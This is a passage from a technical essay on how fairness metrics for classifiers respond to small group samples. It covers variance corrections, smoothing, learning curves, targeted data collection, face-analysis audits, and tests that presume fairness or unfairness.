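where σ̂_k is the standard error estimated from the sample. The statistician William Cochran introduced the same correction in 1954 for combining the results of different experiments. In all four simulated scenarios, with equal or unequal group sizes and equal or unequal performance, the corrected estimates centred on the true variance.

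This also largely removes the reward for collecting more data. If the estimate is right on average at any sample size, testing more people doesn't improve the expected score. It only makes the score more precise, so a developer is more likely to pass if the true variance is within the tolerance and less likely to pass if it isn't.

The correction leaves some of the reward in place. A variance cannot be negative, so Lum and colleagues follow the convention of replacing negative estimates with zero, which raises the average estimate again. By a rough calculation for groups with identical true accuracy, about 48% of the original bias remains when there are two groups, and about 6% when there are 100 of equal size. The correction also fails for groups with a single member. Their observed accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the estimated standard error is zero and there is nothing to subtract. Lum and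 colleagues found many such groups when they divided a common benchmark dataset by race and ten-year age band.

An auditor will usually want a range as well as an estimate. One common method is the bootstrap: draw a new sample of the same size from the people already tested, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this many times. Lum and colleagues found that the bootstrap brings the bias back. The original sample already contains noise, and each redraw adds nearly as much again, so subtracting the noise once is not enough. Their double-corrected estimator subtracts, for each group,

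2Y*_k(1 − Y*_k)/n_k − Y*_k(1 − Y*_k)/n_k²,

where Y*_k is the group's performance in the redrawn sample. They then checked how often ranges meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time did so, in 1,000 simulations of each scenario with 100 groups.

| Group sizes | True accuracy | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
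| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The two zeros in the uncorrected column were almost inevitable, because a range can contain a true variance of zero only if some redrawn samples show exactly the same accuracy in all 100 groups. The figures for unequal accuracy are better evidence. In those cases, the uncorrected ranges missed the true value more than four times out of five.

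Lum and colleagues also tried the method on the Adult census data, which cover 48,842 people. They trained a classifier on 70% of the data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and it was 87.3% accurate on the rest. White people made up 86% of this test set and American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%. The oldest of eight age groups, 85 to 95, made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

The metric here was the true positive rate, the proportion of high earners whom the classifier identified as such. Without a correction, the ranges for the variance across groups excluded zero for both race and age, which an auditor would read as firm evidence of unequal treatment. With the double correction, both ranges included zero. The true positive rate depends only on the high earners in each group, so the effective sample was even smaller than the group sizes suggest. The corrected result therefore leaves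 open whether the classifier was equally good for everyone.

### Leaving out or merging small groups

A developer can also respond to a noisy gap by removing the group from the comparison, as the bank could with group B. With only two groups, this leaves no gap to measure. Collecting more data does not achieve that. In the two-group example, even a classifier with no true gap has an expected score of 0.9 points after the developer tests 1,600 people from the small group. With more than two groups, removing one cannot increase the max–min difference, because the best and worst of the remaining groups cannot be further apart than before. Equality-based metrics therefore reward collecting more data about a group only if someone other than the developer decides that the group must be in the comparison.

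Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, shows how much a few people can change a fairness metric. One test set, from data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, contained 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. For one model, the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rates was 1.000, the worst possible score. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set removed only those eight defendants, but it reduced the gap to 0.296. A rate based on one defendant can only be 0 or 1, so an extreme result was almost bound to occur.

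The small groups also made a fairness adjustment appear to increase disparity. Narla adjusted a second model to classify similar proportions of each racial group as likely to reoffend. Across all groups, the largest difference in these proportions rose from 0.545 to 0.714. Among groups with at least 30 people, the largest difference fell from 0.385 to 0.187.

Leaving out the eight defendants is a reasonable way to find out whether the repair worked for the larger groups. As a rule for audits, however, it gives developers a strong incentive to drop small groups instead of collecting more data on them. Dropping a group requires no new data, whereas finding 30 Native American defendants at a rate of one in 1,235 would mean testing about 37,000 people. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups may further marginalise the people in them. A developer could instead keep the groups and report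 their results with wide ranges, but could not then summarise the audit in one number.

Merging groups has a similar effect but attracts less attention. The merged group's rate is a weighted average of the original rates, so it lies between them, and the max–min difference cannot increase. For the same reason, an auditor who divides women into Black women and white women can find a larger gap but never a smaller one. Reporting the larger gap is appropriate if the finer groups reveal real differences, but a developer who wants a good score still has a reason to record only broad groups.

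Researchers often merge small groups for practical reasons. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) combined the Native American category with "other" in the Adult data because both were so small. Even then, dividing people by gender, nationality and race left one group with five people, while the smallest group by gender and nationality alone had 963.

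### Ratios between groups

Some metrics divide one group's rate by another's instead of subtracting. In differential fairness, which *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) introduced, the ratio must stay within fixed limits for every outcome and every pair of groups:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group i) / P(outcome | group j) ≤ e^ε.

Here ε limits the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' chances of an outcome, so it is not measured in percentage points. Perfect equality gives ε = 0. In the paper's worked hiring example, ε is 2.337, so one group's chance of an outcome can be up to 10.35 times another's. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) extended the definition to true and false positive rates.

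Ratios make sense when outcomes are rare. If a bank approves 2% of one group and 4% of another, the difference is only 2 points, but members of the second group are twice as likely to get a loan. Small samples are also most misleading when outcomes are rare. If the true approval rate is 5% and an auditor looks at 25 people, there is a 28% chance that none of them has been approved. A difference metric would then be off by 5 points, but a ratio with zero in the denominator would be infinite or undefined. With 100 people, the chance of seeing no approvals falls to about 0.6%, so developers have a strong reason to test more people, unless the auditor excludes groups with undefined scores.

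Foulds and colleagues measured the instability by comparing estimates from 1% of a dataset with estimates from all of it. On the Adult data, the plain estimate of ε was off by 2.1 on average, or a factor of about eight in the ratio. The average error for Kearns and colleagues' share-weighted score was 0.028. The two errors are in different units and can't be compared directly, but Foulds and colleagues expected the weighted score to be somewhat more stable because it gives small groups less weight and uses differences rather than ratios. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) still lists data sparsity as a weakness of the max–min ratio.

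The usual remedy for zero counts is smoothing, which means adding a few imaginary people to each group before calculating its rate. If N₁ of the N people in a group have the outcome, the smoothed rate is

(N₁ + a) / (N + a + b),

where the auditor chooses a and b. The choice can determine the result. If nobody in a group of 25 has the outcome, setting a and b to 1 gives a rate of 3.7%, and setting both to 0.01 gives 0.04%. Compared with another group's rate of 10%, the ratio is 2.7 in the first case and 250 in the second.

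Morina and colleagues note that large smoothing constants introduce bias, while small ones do not solve the problem. They report ε ≈ 8.14 for false positive rates on the Adult data, a ratio of more than 3,400. A ratio that large requires some group's false positive rate to be below 1 in 3,400. A group with fewer than 3,400 members could have a rate that low only if it had no false positives, and then the smoothing constants determine the ratio. In a separate experiment with artificial data, where one of six groups made up only 5% of the sample, all their estimation methods approached the true value of 2.94 as the dataset grew, whatever constants they used.

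More elaborate methods borrow information from other groups. Briscoe and colleagues' method, cross-prior smoothing, adds imaginary people to a group's data, with results that match those of everyone outside the group. They tested it by repeatedly drawing samples of 5 to 150 people from larger groups. In every experiment, the smoothed estimates were closer to the full group's results than the raw estimates were.

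When smoothing is part of a fairness metric, however, it can reward a lack of data. With n real people and λ imaginary ones, a true difference between the group and everyone else shrinks on average to n/(n + λ) of its size. In the bank's first test, the classifier was right about 18 of the 25 people from group B, or 72%. Adding 20 imaginary people at group A's accuracy of 80% gives (18 + 16)/45, or 75.6%. The gap falls from 8 points to 4.4, so the classifier passes a 5-point tolerance. With 400 people from B at the same 72%, the smoothed accuracy is 72.4% and the gap is 7.6 points, so the classifier fails.

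Briscoe and colleagues' test of the method on COMPAS includes the extreme case where an auditor has little or no data on Black defendants and uses the results for all other races as a stand-in. This is closer to the truth than assuming that all four combinations of prediction and outcome are equally common. But according to their figures, COMPAS was right about 62% of Black defendants and 70% of everyone else, so an auditor with no data on Black defendants would record a gap of zero when the true gap was 8 points.

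## Whether more data on a group narrows the gap

A metric that discourages developers from collecting more training data on a group does the group little harm if that data would not have improved the model for its members. Much of the case against such metrics therefore depends on the assumption that adding examples from a group usually improves the model for that group. Experiments support this assumption for some groups and tasks but not for others.

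### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided a group's error rate into three parts, each with its own remedy.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the information available. Two applicants may have identical records, yet one repays a loan and the other does not. More applicants don't help here, but a new feature that tells the two apart does.
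- Bias is the error that comes from the type of model. A straight line cannot follow a curved relationship, however many examples or features the developer adds, so the developer needs a more flexible model. (This has nothing to do with the upward bias of measured gaps.)
- Variance is the error that comes from the accident of which examples were in the training data. A model built from 50 people would have come out differently with another 50. More examples reduce this part.

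If N, B and V stand for the three parts, the error rate for group G is N(G) + B(G) + V(G), and the gap between groups 1 and 2 is

|(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|.

Suppose the bank's classifier is wrong about 20% of group A (17 points of noise, 2 of bias and 1 of variance) and 28% of group B (18 points of noise, 2 of bias and 8 of variance). If the bank collects enough data on B to cut its variance to 1 point, the gap falls from 8 points to 1. If B's 28% instead consisted of 25 points of noise, 2 of bias and 1 of variance, no amount of extra data on B would narrow the gap much.

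The parts can also cancel. If B had 10 points of noise, 2 of bias and 8 of variance, its error rate would be 20%, the same as A's. Extra data could cut B's error rate to 13% and open a gap of 7 points. The model would be better for B and no worse for A, but it would score lower on an equality-based metric.

For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues subtract the variance for people a typical model gets wrong. With only two possible answers, a model that departs from the wrong one gives the right one, so a more stable model makes more mistakes for these people.

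Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a developer can close the gap only by measuring something new or by adding errors of the other two kinds, which usually means making predictions worse for the better-served group. They set aside mistakes in the recorded outcomes. If a bank's past staff wrongly recorded members of B as defaulting, more records from the same staff would only reinforce the mistake in the model.

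### Predicting the value of more data

A developer can estimate what more data would achieve before paying for them. Chen and colleagues trained models on random subsets of different sizes, measured each group's error on people they had held out, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. They then fitted a learning curve to each group:

error(n) = a · n^(−b) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It is hard to estimate because the first term dominates at the sample sizes people usually have.

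They applied this to predicting income in the Adult census data. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in false negative rates (the proportion of high earners the model missed) fell by 40%. Trained on most of the dataset, the model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, a gap of 6 points. Based on the fitted curves, the gap would be about 4 points with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates was 7.8 points, and its limit on the fitted curves was about 8, so more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

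These forecasts are rough, since the women's false negative rate alone had a margin of error of 6.4 points. They also describe a larger dataset with the same mix of men and women, not one with a larger share of women.

Closing some of the remaining gap seemed to require better features. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

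Their second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. Error fell for every ethnic group as the training set grew, but only some of the differences between groups narrowed.

The most favourable forecast came from book reviews, where the model predicted ratings from the text. Its mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The curves suggested that sampling more books by the less represented gender might eliminate the difference, but Chen and colleagues did not collect more books to test this.

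### A group's own examples and everyone else's

Members of other groups can also teach a model something about G. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore gave the learning curve a second term:

error(G) = σ² · n_G^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ,

where n_G is the number of training examples from G and n is the number from all groups together. If σ is zero, a developer can improve the model for G equally well with examples from anyone. If τ is zero, only examples from G help.

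Rolf and colleagues fitted this curve to five datasets and found examples near both extremes. In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, each group's error depended almost entirely on how many examples of its own it had. For animals p was 0.47, so ten times as many animal photographs would shrink the first term by 66%. For women in the Adult data p was only 0.018, and ten times as many women would shrink it by 4%. They warn against taking such estimates literally, because quite different values can fit the same data.

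The exponents give a rough idea of whether better performance could offset the penalty in the share-weighted score. In the example from Himmelreich and colleagues, raising G's share from 1% to 20% takes about 25 times as many examples from G, and the developer breaks even only if accuracy for G rises from 15% to 81%. Accuracy would just reach 81% if all of G's error shrank at the rate for animal photographs. If it shrank at the rate for patients aged 55 and over in a set of skin images, where the exponent was 0.20, accuracy would reach 55% and the score would be seven times worse than before.

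Even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy may want extra data on small groups. If the groups differ only in size, Rolf and colleagues show that the best share of the training data for G is proportional to

(G's share of the population)^(1/(p+1)).

With p = 1, a group with 10% of the population should make up 25% of the training data. Compared with a 10% share, this lowers the part of the overall error that depends on each group's own examples by a fifth. A group's first examples reduce its error the most, and a small group still has few examples when a large one already has many.

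The best share is hard to find in practice. Rolf and colleagues took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, fitted the curves, and calculated the mix that would minimise error on the worse-served genre. On average, this mix beat both equal numbers and population shares, with no loss of overall accuracy. But across ten repetitions, the recommended share of one genre in a training set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

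More data can also make a model less accurate. The skin images came from several studies. The largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images showed harmless lesions. Rolf and colleagues trained one model with the SONIC images and one without, then tested both on images from the other studies. The model trained without SONIC ranked a malignant lesion above a harmless one 90.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the model trained with it. SONIC is a source of images and not a demographic group, but a developer who recruits members of a minority through one new clinic could run into the same problem.

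### When a group's share makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, separated the effect of a training set's group mix from the effect of its size. They trained models on a random part of a dataset, then trained each model further on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose in steps from 0% to 100%.

Training on more data from a group changed accuracy for that group by between zero and about 14 points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included no images from that source.

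Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor the model's poor performance on it predicted how much extra data would help, though developers commonly assume that both do. Patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, yet increasing their share brought no improvement. Alloula and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which adding medical images of women to the data left accuracy for women unchanged or sometimes lowered it.

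Their own explanation concerns how the model represents people internally. Before it gives an answer, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. If the lists for two groups look alike among people with the same diagnosis, examples from either group teach the model the same thing. Alloula and colleagues measure the difference by the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If that distance is at most ε, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most

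2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

Here ε is a distance, not a tolerance. The guarantee is loose. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the distance between high and low digits was 0.17, and at that distance the guarantee allows a change of 34 points. Real datasets provide better evidence, since groups that were further apart were consistently more sensitive to their share of the data.

Alloula and colleagues then further trained two large radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the new training data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A hospital adapting such a model may therefore gain more from a more varied set of X-ray views than from equal numbers of men and women.

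Alloula and colleagues replaced examples from one group with examples from another, so a result of zero means that the two kinds were equally useful, not that extra data on a group are useless. Their models had also seen every group in the first round of training. When they trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large. They acknowledge that a company could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

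Groups can also need different amounts of data. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, analysed a simplified mathematical model in which they could calculate accuracy exactly. A group with 10% of the data could have the higher accuracy if its members varied little, and two groups with equal shares could have unequal accuracy if one varied more. Training a separate model for each group tended to give worse results for the smaller group, because its model could not learn from the larger group's data.

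The effect of more data also depends on which members of a group the developer adds. In face recognition, *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) compared training on the most representative half of the people in each ethnic group with training on the least representative half. The difference was nearly three points for African faces. For certain ethnicities, some models trained on much less data beat the model trained on everyone. A metric based on the number of people recorded rewards useful and useless additions equally.

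### Sampling from the worst-off group

If the value of data varies so much, a developer could use the model's errors to choose what to collect. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) proposed a simple loop for this in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*. The developer tests the current model on a comparison set from each group, finds the group with the highest error, draws one new example from that group, adjusts the model slightly, and repeats the process.

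For standard methods such as logistic regression, Abernethy and colleagues prove that this method approaches the best performance on the worst-off group that the model type can achieve. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound on the remaining shortfall. A second source of error depends on the size of the smallest comparison set, because the developer may pick the wrong group by chance when that set contains few people. So the method needs evaluation data on small groups as well as training data.

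Abernethy and colleagues tested their method, which draws new examples from the group with the highest error, on 101,766 hospital records to predict which patients would return. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the error for the two oldest age groups, which had the highest error. On two smaller datasets, error also fell for the worst-off group but usually rose for the others. If a group's data were very noisy, its error would stay the highest, so it would receive every new example without benefiting much. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some of the examples from the whole population to limit this.

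Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, object that the loop ignores how much an example costs and how much it helps. In their invented example, a researcher has a budget of 1,000 units to label satellite images from four countries. An image costs 2 units in country 3 and 1 unit elsewhere. An image from country 2 is half as informative about its own country as an image from any of the other three is about its own. Each image also helps somewhat with the other countries. Higher numbers in the table mean better performance.

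| Strategy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Sample the worst-off | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

Sampling from the worst-off country means buying about 467 images from country 2 and 133 from each of the others. The highest average comes from buying 500 each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the other two. Cai and colleagues call the worst-off strategy suboptimal because they judge it by the average. If the goal is to maximize worst-group performance, 18.8 is the best result the budget allows. The example shows that a metric based on average performance can reward a developer for collecting no data from some groups.

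Developers often cannot buy examples from a chosen group alone and have to buy from hospitals or websites with different mixes of people. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) describes how to divide a budget among such sources. The developer buys the combination that gives the largest effective sample for the target population, then reweights the examples to match that population. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) concludes that when groups differ greatly, a planner should sample them more evenly, even if the planner cares more about one of them.

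### Commercial face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These results gave the companies an unusually public reason to improve their models for darker-skinned women.

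*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) re-tested the three companies named in the first audit: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which sells Face++. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and 8.66% of people overall. For Kairos the figures were 22.50% and 6.60%.

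The contrast suggests that publicity made a difference, although nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so their earlier error rates are unknown. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from new data. According to Rolf and colleagues, companies responded to the first audit by collecting extra data on the groups they served badly. But an outside auditor sees only a service's answers before and after an update, and cannot tell whether an improvement came from new training data, a new model or a different cut-off.

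An experiment can separate them. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex and trained models to find the faces in them. The models did notably worse on Black faces, and leaving Black people out of the training data widened the disparity between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group. For this task at least, data on the worst-served group do affect the disparity.

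The error rates from 2018 and 2019 are out of date because the companies have replaced those versions. The official test that researchers still cite is also from 2019 and covered face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false match rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

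A later academic audit, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), found that every service it tested was less accurate at guessing the sex of women than of men from the same region. On photographs of cricketers from richer countries, the difference was nearly 3 percentage points for Microsoft and nearly 10 for Face++. A company can therefore do much better on a published test set and still have a large gap on other photographs.

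### How companies obtained the faces

Some of the extra faces came from people who had not knowingly agreed to contribute. In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs from Flickr, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. In March, NBC News reported that people in the photographs had not been told about their use. In October 2019, the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and paid them with $5 gift cards. Some contractors said their managers had told them to hide that they were recording faces. Google suspended the project.

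These faces can improve a company's score on a fairness metric as much as those of informed volunteers. Rolf and colleagues, who favour collecting more data, warn that campaigns aimed at particular groups can bypass consent and subject people to more surveillance. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, add that companies may use sensitive data for purposes people never agreed to. They also argue that the pursuit of fairness can become a justification for more surveillance, which may harm the groups it is supposed to help.

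Recording who belongs to which group raises similar problems. Andrus and Villeneuve consider asking people directly the least risky method. It probably also gives the most accurate labels, but many people decline to answer. Companies can instead pay workers to label photographs or use software to guess a person's group, both without that person's knowledge. Guessing by software is the least accurate method when used alone, but it is very common because it is cheap and easy.

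Companies also have a legal reason not to check their own systems for discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that a company that finds it and has no plan to correct it may be easier to sue.

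## Tests that presume fairness and tests that presume unfairness

A test that presumes fairness passes a model unless the data prove it unfair. Because the test treats a lack of evidence as a pass, it protects a company that would rather not look for discrimination. A test that presumes unfairness fails the model unless the data prove it good enough for every group. Himmelreich and colleagues sketched a metric of each kind to illustrate their desiderata.

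### The optimist's and pessimist's scores

Both metrics use each group's measured accuracy, m, and the number of its members in the data, n. The formulas differ only in a sign:

optimist's score = lowest value over all groups of m + 1.64·√(m(1−m)/n)

pessimist's score = lowest value over all groups of m − 1.64·√(m(1−m)/n)

The square root is the standard error. In large samples, a group's true accuracy is below the upper limit about 95% of the time, and above the lower limit equally often. The model passes if its score is at least the accuracy required by whoever sets the rule.

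For a group with a measured accuracy of 0.6, the two limits are as follows.

| Members of the group in the data | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

In the bank's first test, the classifier correctly classified 80% of 400 people from group A and 72% of 25 people from group B. The upper limits are 0.833 for A and 0.867 for B, so the optimist's score is 0.833 and comes from A, the group with the better results. The pessimist's score is 0.573 and comes from B. If the bank tests 400 people from B and accuracy is still 72%, the optimist's score falls to 0.757 and the pessimist's rises to 0.683. The extra data would therefore move the bank from passing to failing the optimist's test if the required accuracy is 80%, and from failing to passing the pessimist's test if it is 65%.

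### Enough accuracy or equal accuracy

Both formulas check whether each group reaches the required accuracy. They don't compare groups with one another, so it makes no difference how far some groups exceed it. This corresponds to what philosophers call sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough but does not require equality as such.

This removes the reward for levelling down. If the bank again changes 32 correct answers for group A to wrong ones, the optimist's score drops from 0.833 to 0.757, and the pessimist's stays at 0.573 because group B still determines it. Making predictions worse for one group lowers that group's limit and leaves the other limits alone, so the lowest of them cannot rise. (The formulas break this rule only where they give values above 1 or below 0, which cannot turn a fail into a pass.)

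A test that only requires a minimum accuracy for each group can pass a model with a large gap between groups. If the minimum is 75%, a model that is correct for 99% of one group and 80% of another can pass, given enough data, even if the test presumes unfairness. Someone who loses a job to a member of the better-served group may reasonably object that 80% is not good enough when others get 99%. Most researchers on intersectional fairness do compare groups, and Monnier and colleagues found that they usually report the largest disparity affecting any subgroup.

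A required accuracy may also be unachievable. Suppose that for some group, what Chen and colleagues call noise, the error that even the best possible rule would make, is 30 percentage points. No model can then reach 75% accuracy for that group with the information available, so a sufficiency rule that requires 75% rejects every model. That is the right result if no one should use a model with lower accuracy, but the rule is a pointless obstacle if someone picked 75% without checking what was achievable.

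### What a developer gains by testing more people

Suppose the required accuracy is 75% and only one small group is in doubt. The next table gives the chance of passing for a good classifier, whose true accuracy for that group is 80%, and for a poor one, whose true accuracy is 65%. The figures follow from the binomial distribution and are not in the paper.

| People tested from the group | Optimist's test, good classifier | Optimist's test, poor classifier | Pessimist's test, good classifier | Pessimist's test, poor classifier |
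|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99% | 77% | 23% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 30% | 36% | under 1% |
| 400 | over 99% | under 1% | 79% | under 1% |
| 1,600 | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |

Under the optimist's test, a larger sample doesn't help the developer of the good classifier pass, and it leaves the developer of the poor one with almost no chance of passing. A developer who doesn't know which kind of classifier they have therefore does best by testing as few people as possible.

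Under the pessimist's test, the same developer should test as many people as they can, because a good classifier needs the data to pass and a poor one fails at any sample size. With a fixed tolerance for gaps, a developer who suspected a problem did better with a small sample. Under the pessimist's test, choosing a sample of only 25 people raises the chance of passing by at most one percentage point, however strongly the developer suspects a problem.

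The developer can also pass by improving the classifier. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, give a general formula for the sample an audit needs. Applied to the pessimist's test, it says that a classifier with true accuracy p has about an 80% chance of passing when

n ≥ p(1 − p) · (1.64 + 0.84)² / (p − required accuracy)².

The less a classifier exceeds the required accuracy, the more people the developer has to test to show that it is adequate. If the required accuracy is 75%, the developer has to test about 25 people when p is 90%, about 390 when p is 80%, and about 2,700 when p is 77%.

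### Small groups with no errors

The pessimist's formula can reverse its own incentive to collect more data, because the estimated standard error is zero when a classifier makes no mistakes. A group of five people, all classified correctly, therefore gets a score of 1.00, even though a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% gets five out of five right about a third of the time. If the developer then tests 20 more people and the classifier makes one mistake, the score falls to 0.90.

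A developer can exploit this most easily by testing only one person from the group. A classifier with a true accuracy of 65% then has a 65% chance of a perfect score for the group, compared with a 1% chance of reaching 0.75 when the developer tests 25 people.

An exact lower limit repairs the flaw. Instead of estimating a standard error, the auditor looks for the accuracy at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. For n correct answers out of n, that accuracy L satisfies Lⁿ = 0.05, so

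L = 0.05^(1/n).

Five out of five gives 0.55, and 24 out of 25 gives 0.82. The additional data now raise the score despite the mistake.

For a group with no data at all, the exact limits are 0 and 1. A test that presumes unfairness therefore gives a score of 0 and the model fails, while a test that presumes fairness gives that group the best possible result. As with equality-based metrics, the developer has a reason to collect the missing data only if someone else decides which groups the test must include.

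The exact limit also means that a classifier cannot pass with a very small sample. When the required accuracy is 75%, the developer must test at least 11 people from each group, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. The minimum is 29 for a requirement of 90% and 59 for 95%.

### The experiment on 18 datasets

Himmelreich and colleagues also computed the two scores on real data, using subsamples of 10% to 100% of 18 benchmark datasets. Even the optimist's score tended to rise with sample size, although according to their theory it can punish data collection.

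The result is hard to interpret because they computed accuracy on all members of a group, including people in the training data, as they explain in Appendix C. Models tend to do better on examples they trained on. The trend's implications for incentives also depend on whether n in the formula grows with the subsample.

If "all members" means everyone in the full dataset, n stays the same throughout, so the optimist's penalty for a larger n never applies and the score changes only with measured accuracy. Measured accuracy could rise without the model getting any better for new people. Suppose a model trains on 70% of each subsample, and is right about 95% of the people it trained on and 75% of everyone else. Going from a 10% subsample to the whole dataset raises the share of the full dataset used for training from 7% to 70%, and measured accuracy from 76% to 89%.

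If "all members" means everyone in the subsample, n grows tenfold and the penalty applies in full. For a group that goes from 10 members to 100, measured accuracy would have to rise from 60% to about 79% to keep the optimist's limit unchanged. Memorised examples would probably make a rising score less likely here, since models usually fit small training sets more closely than large ones. A rising score would then look like strong evidence that more data had improved the models.

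But the score could also rise because it is the lowest value over many groups. Take a finished classifier that is right 80% of the time for everyone. With a single group, the average optimist's score falls from about 0.93 to 0.83 as the number tested per group grows from 25 to 400. With 100 groups of equal size, it rises from about 0.74 to 0.78, because in small samples a few groups do badly by chance and the worst one determines the score. Groups with one or two members have an even stronger effect. If the classifier is wrong about every member of such a group, the estimated standard error and the optimist's score are both zero, so one misclassified person can reduce the whole model's score to zero unless the auditor leaves such groups out.

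The experiment is therefore evidence that both scores tend to rise as datasets of this kind grow. It can't show that the optimist's score stops punishing extra evaluation data, because that would require testing a fixed model on growing numbers of people it had not seen. Subsampling a whole dataset also shrinks every group together, whereas recruiting more people from one minority changes only that group's size, as in the separate test on four datasets.

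### A recent test that presumes fairness

The size-adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues starts by assuming that a classifier accepts members of a group at the same rate as everyone else. The auditor counts the people accepted and rejected, inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates to calculate a range for that difference. Otherwise, the auditor first treats all possible rates as equally plausible, updates those plausibilities with the counts, draws many plausible sets of rates, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the range. If the range excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation.

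Ferrara and colleagues compared this test with a fixed tolerance of 10 points on COMPAS and Adult, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the fixed tolerance in roughly half of the splits, but the new test found no violation in any. For one large group in Adult, the gap stayed within 10 points, but the new test still detected a violation. Consistency is an advantage, but for small groups it is weak evidence that the answer is right, because a test that can't detect anything in a group also gives the same answer every time.

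That happens to groups below the resolution limit. Suppose a classifier rejects all n members of a group. If the auditor knows the rejection rate for everyone else almost exactly, the lower end of the range for the group's own rate is about

0.025^(1/(n+1)).

This first exceeds 90% when n is 35, which explains the limit of 35 members at a 90% rejection rate. A lender could reject all 34 applicants from a minority while accepting one in ten of everyone else, and the test would report no violation. A lender with 34 such applicants in its test data therefore has a good reason not to look for more. The limit is lower when rejections are less common, but if the classifier rejects half of the population, the test still reports a violation for a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected.

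Large samples create a different problem, because hardly any two groups have exactly equal acceptance rates. With 40,000 people in each group, a test of this kind would flag a true difference of one point, such as 20% against 21%, more than 90% of the time. Someone who sees no harm in a one-point gap would call this a penalty for collecting data. According to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), most existing fairness tests start by assuming that the gap equals a single exact value. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead assumes that the gap lies within a tolerance. This keeps the test from flagging trivial gaps when samples are large, but it can still miss serious gaps when samples are small.

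### Proving that a gap is small

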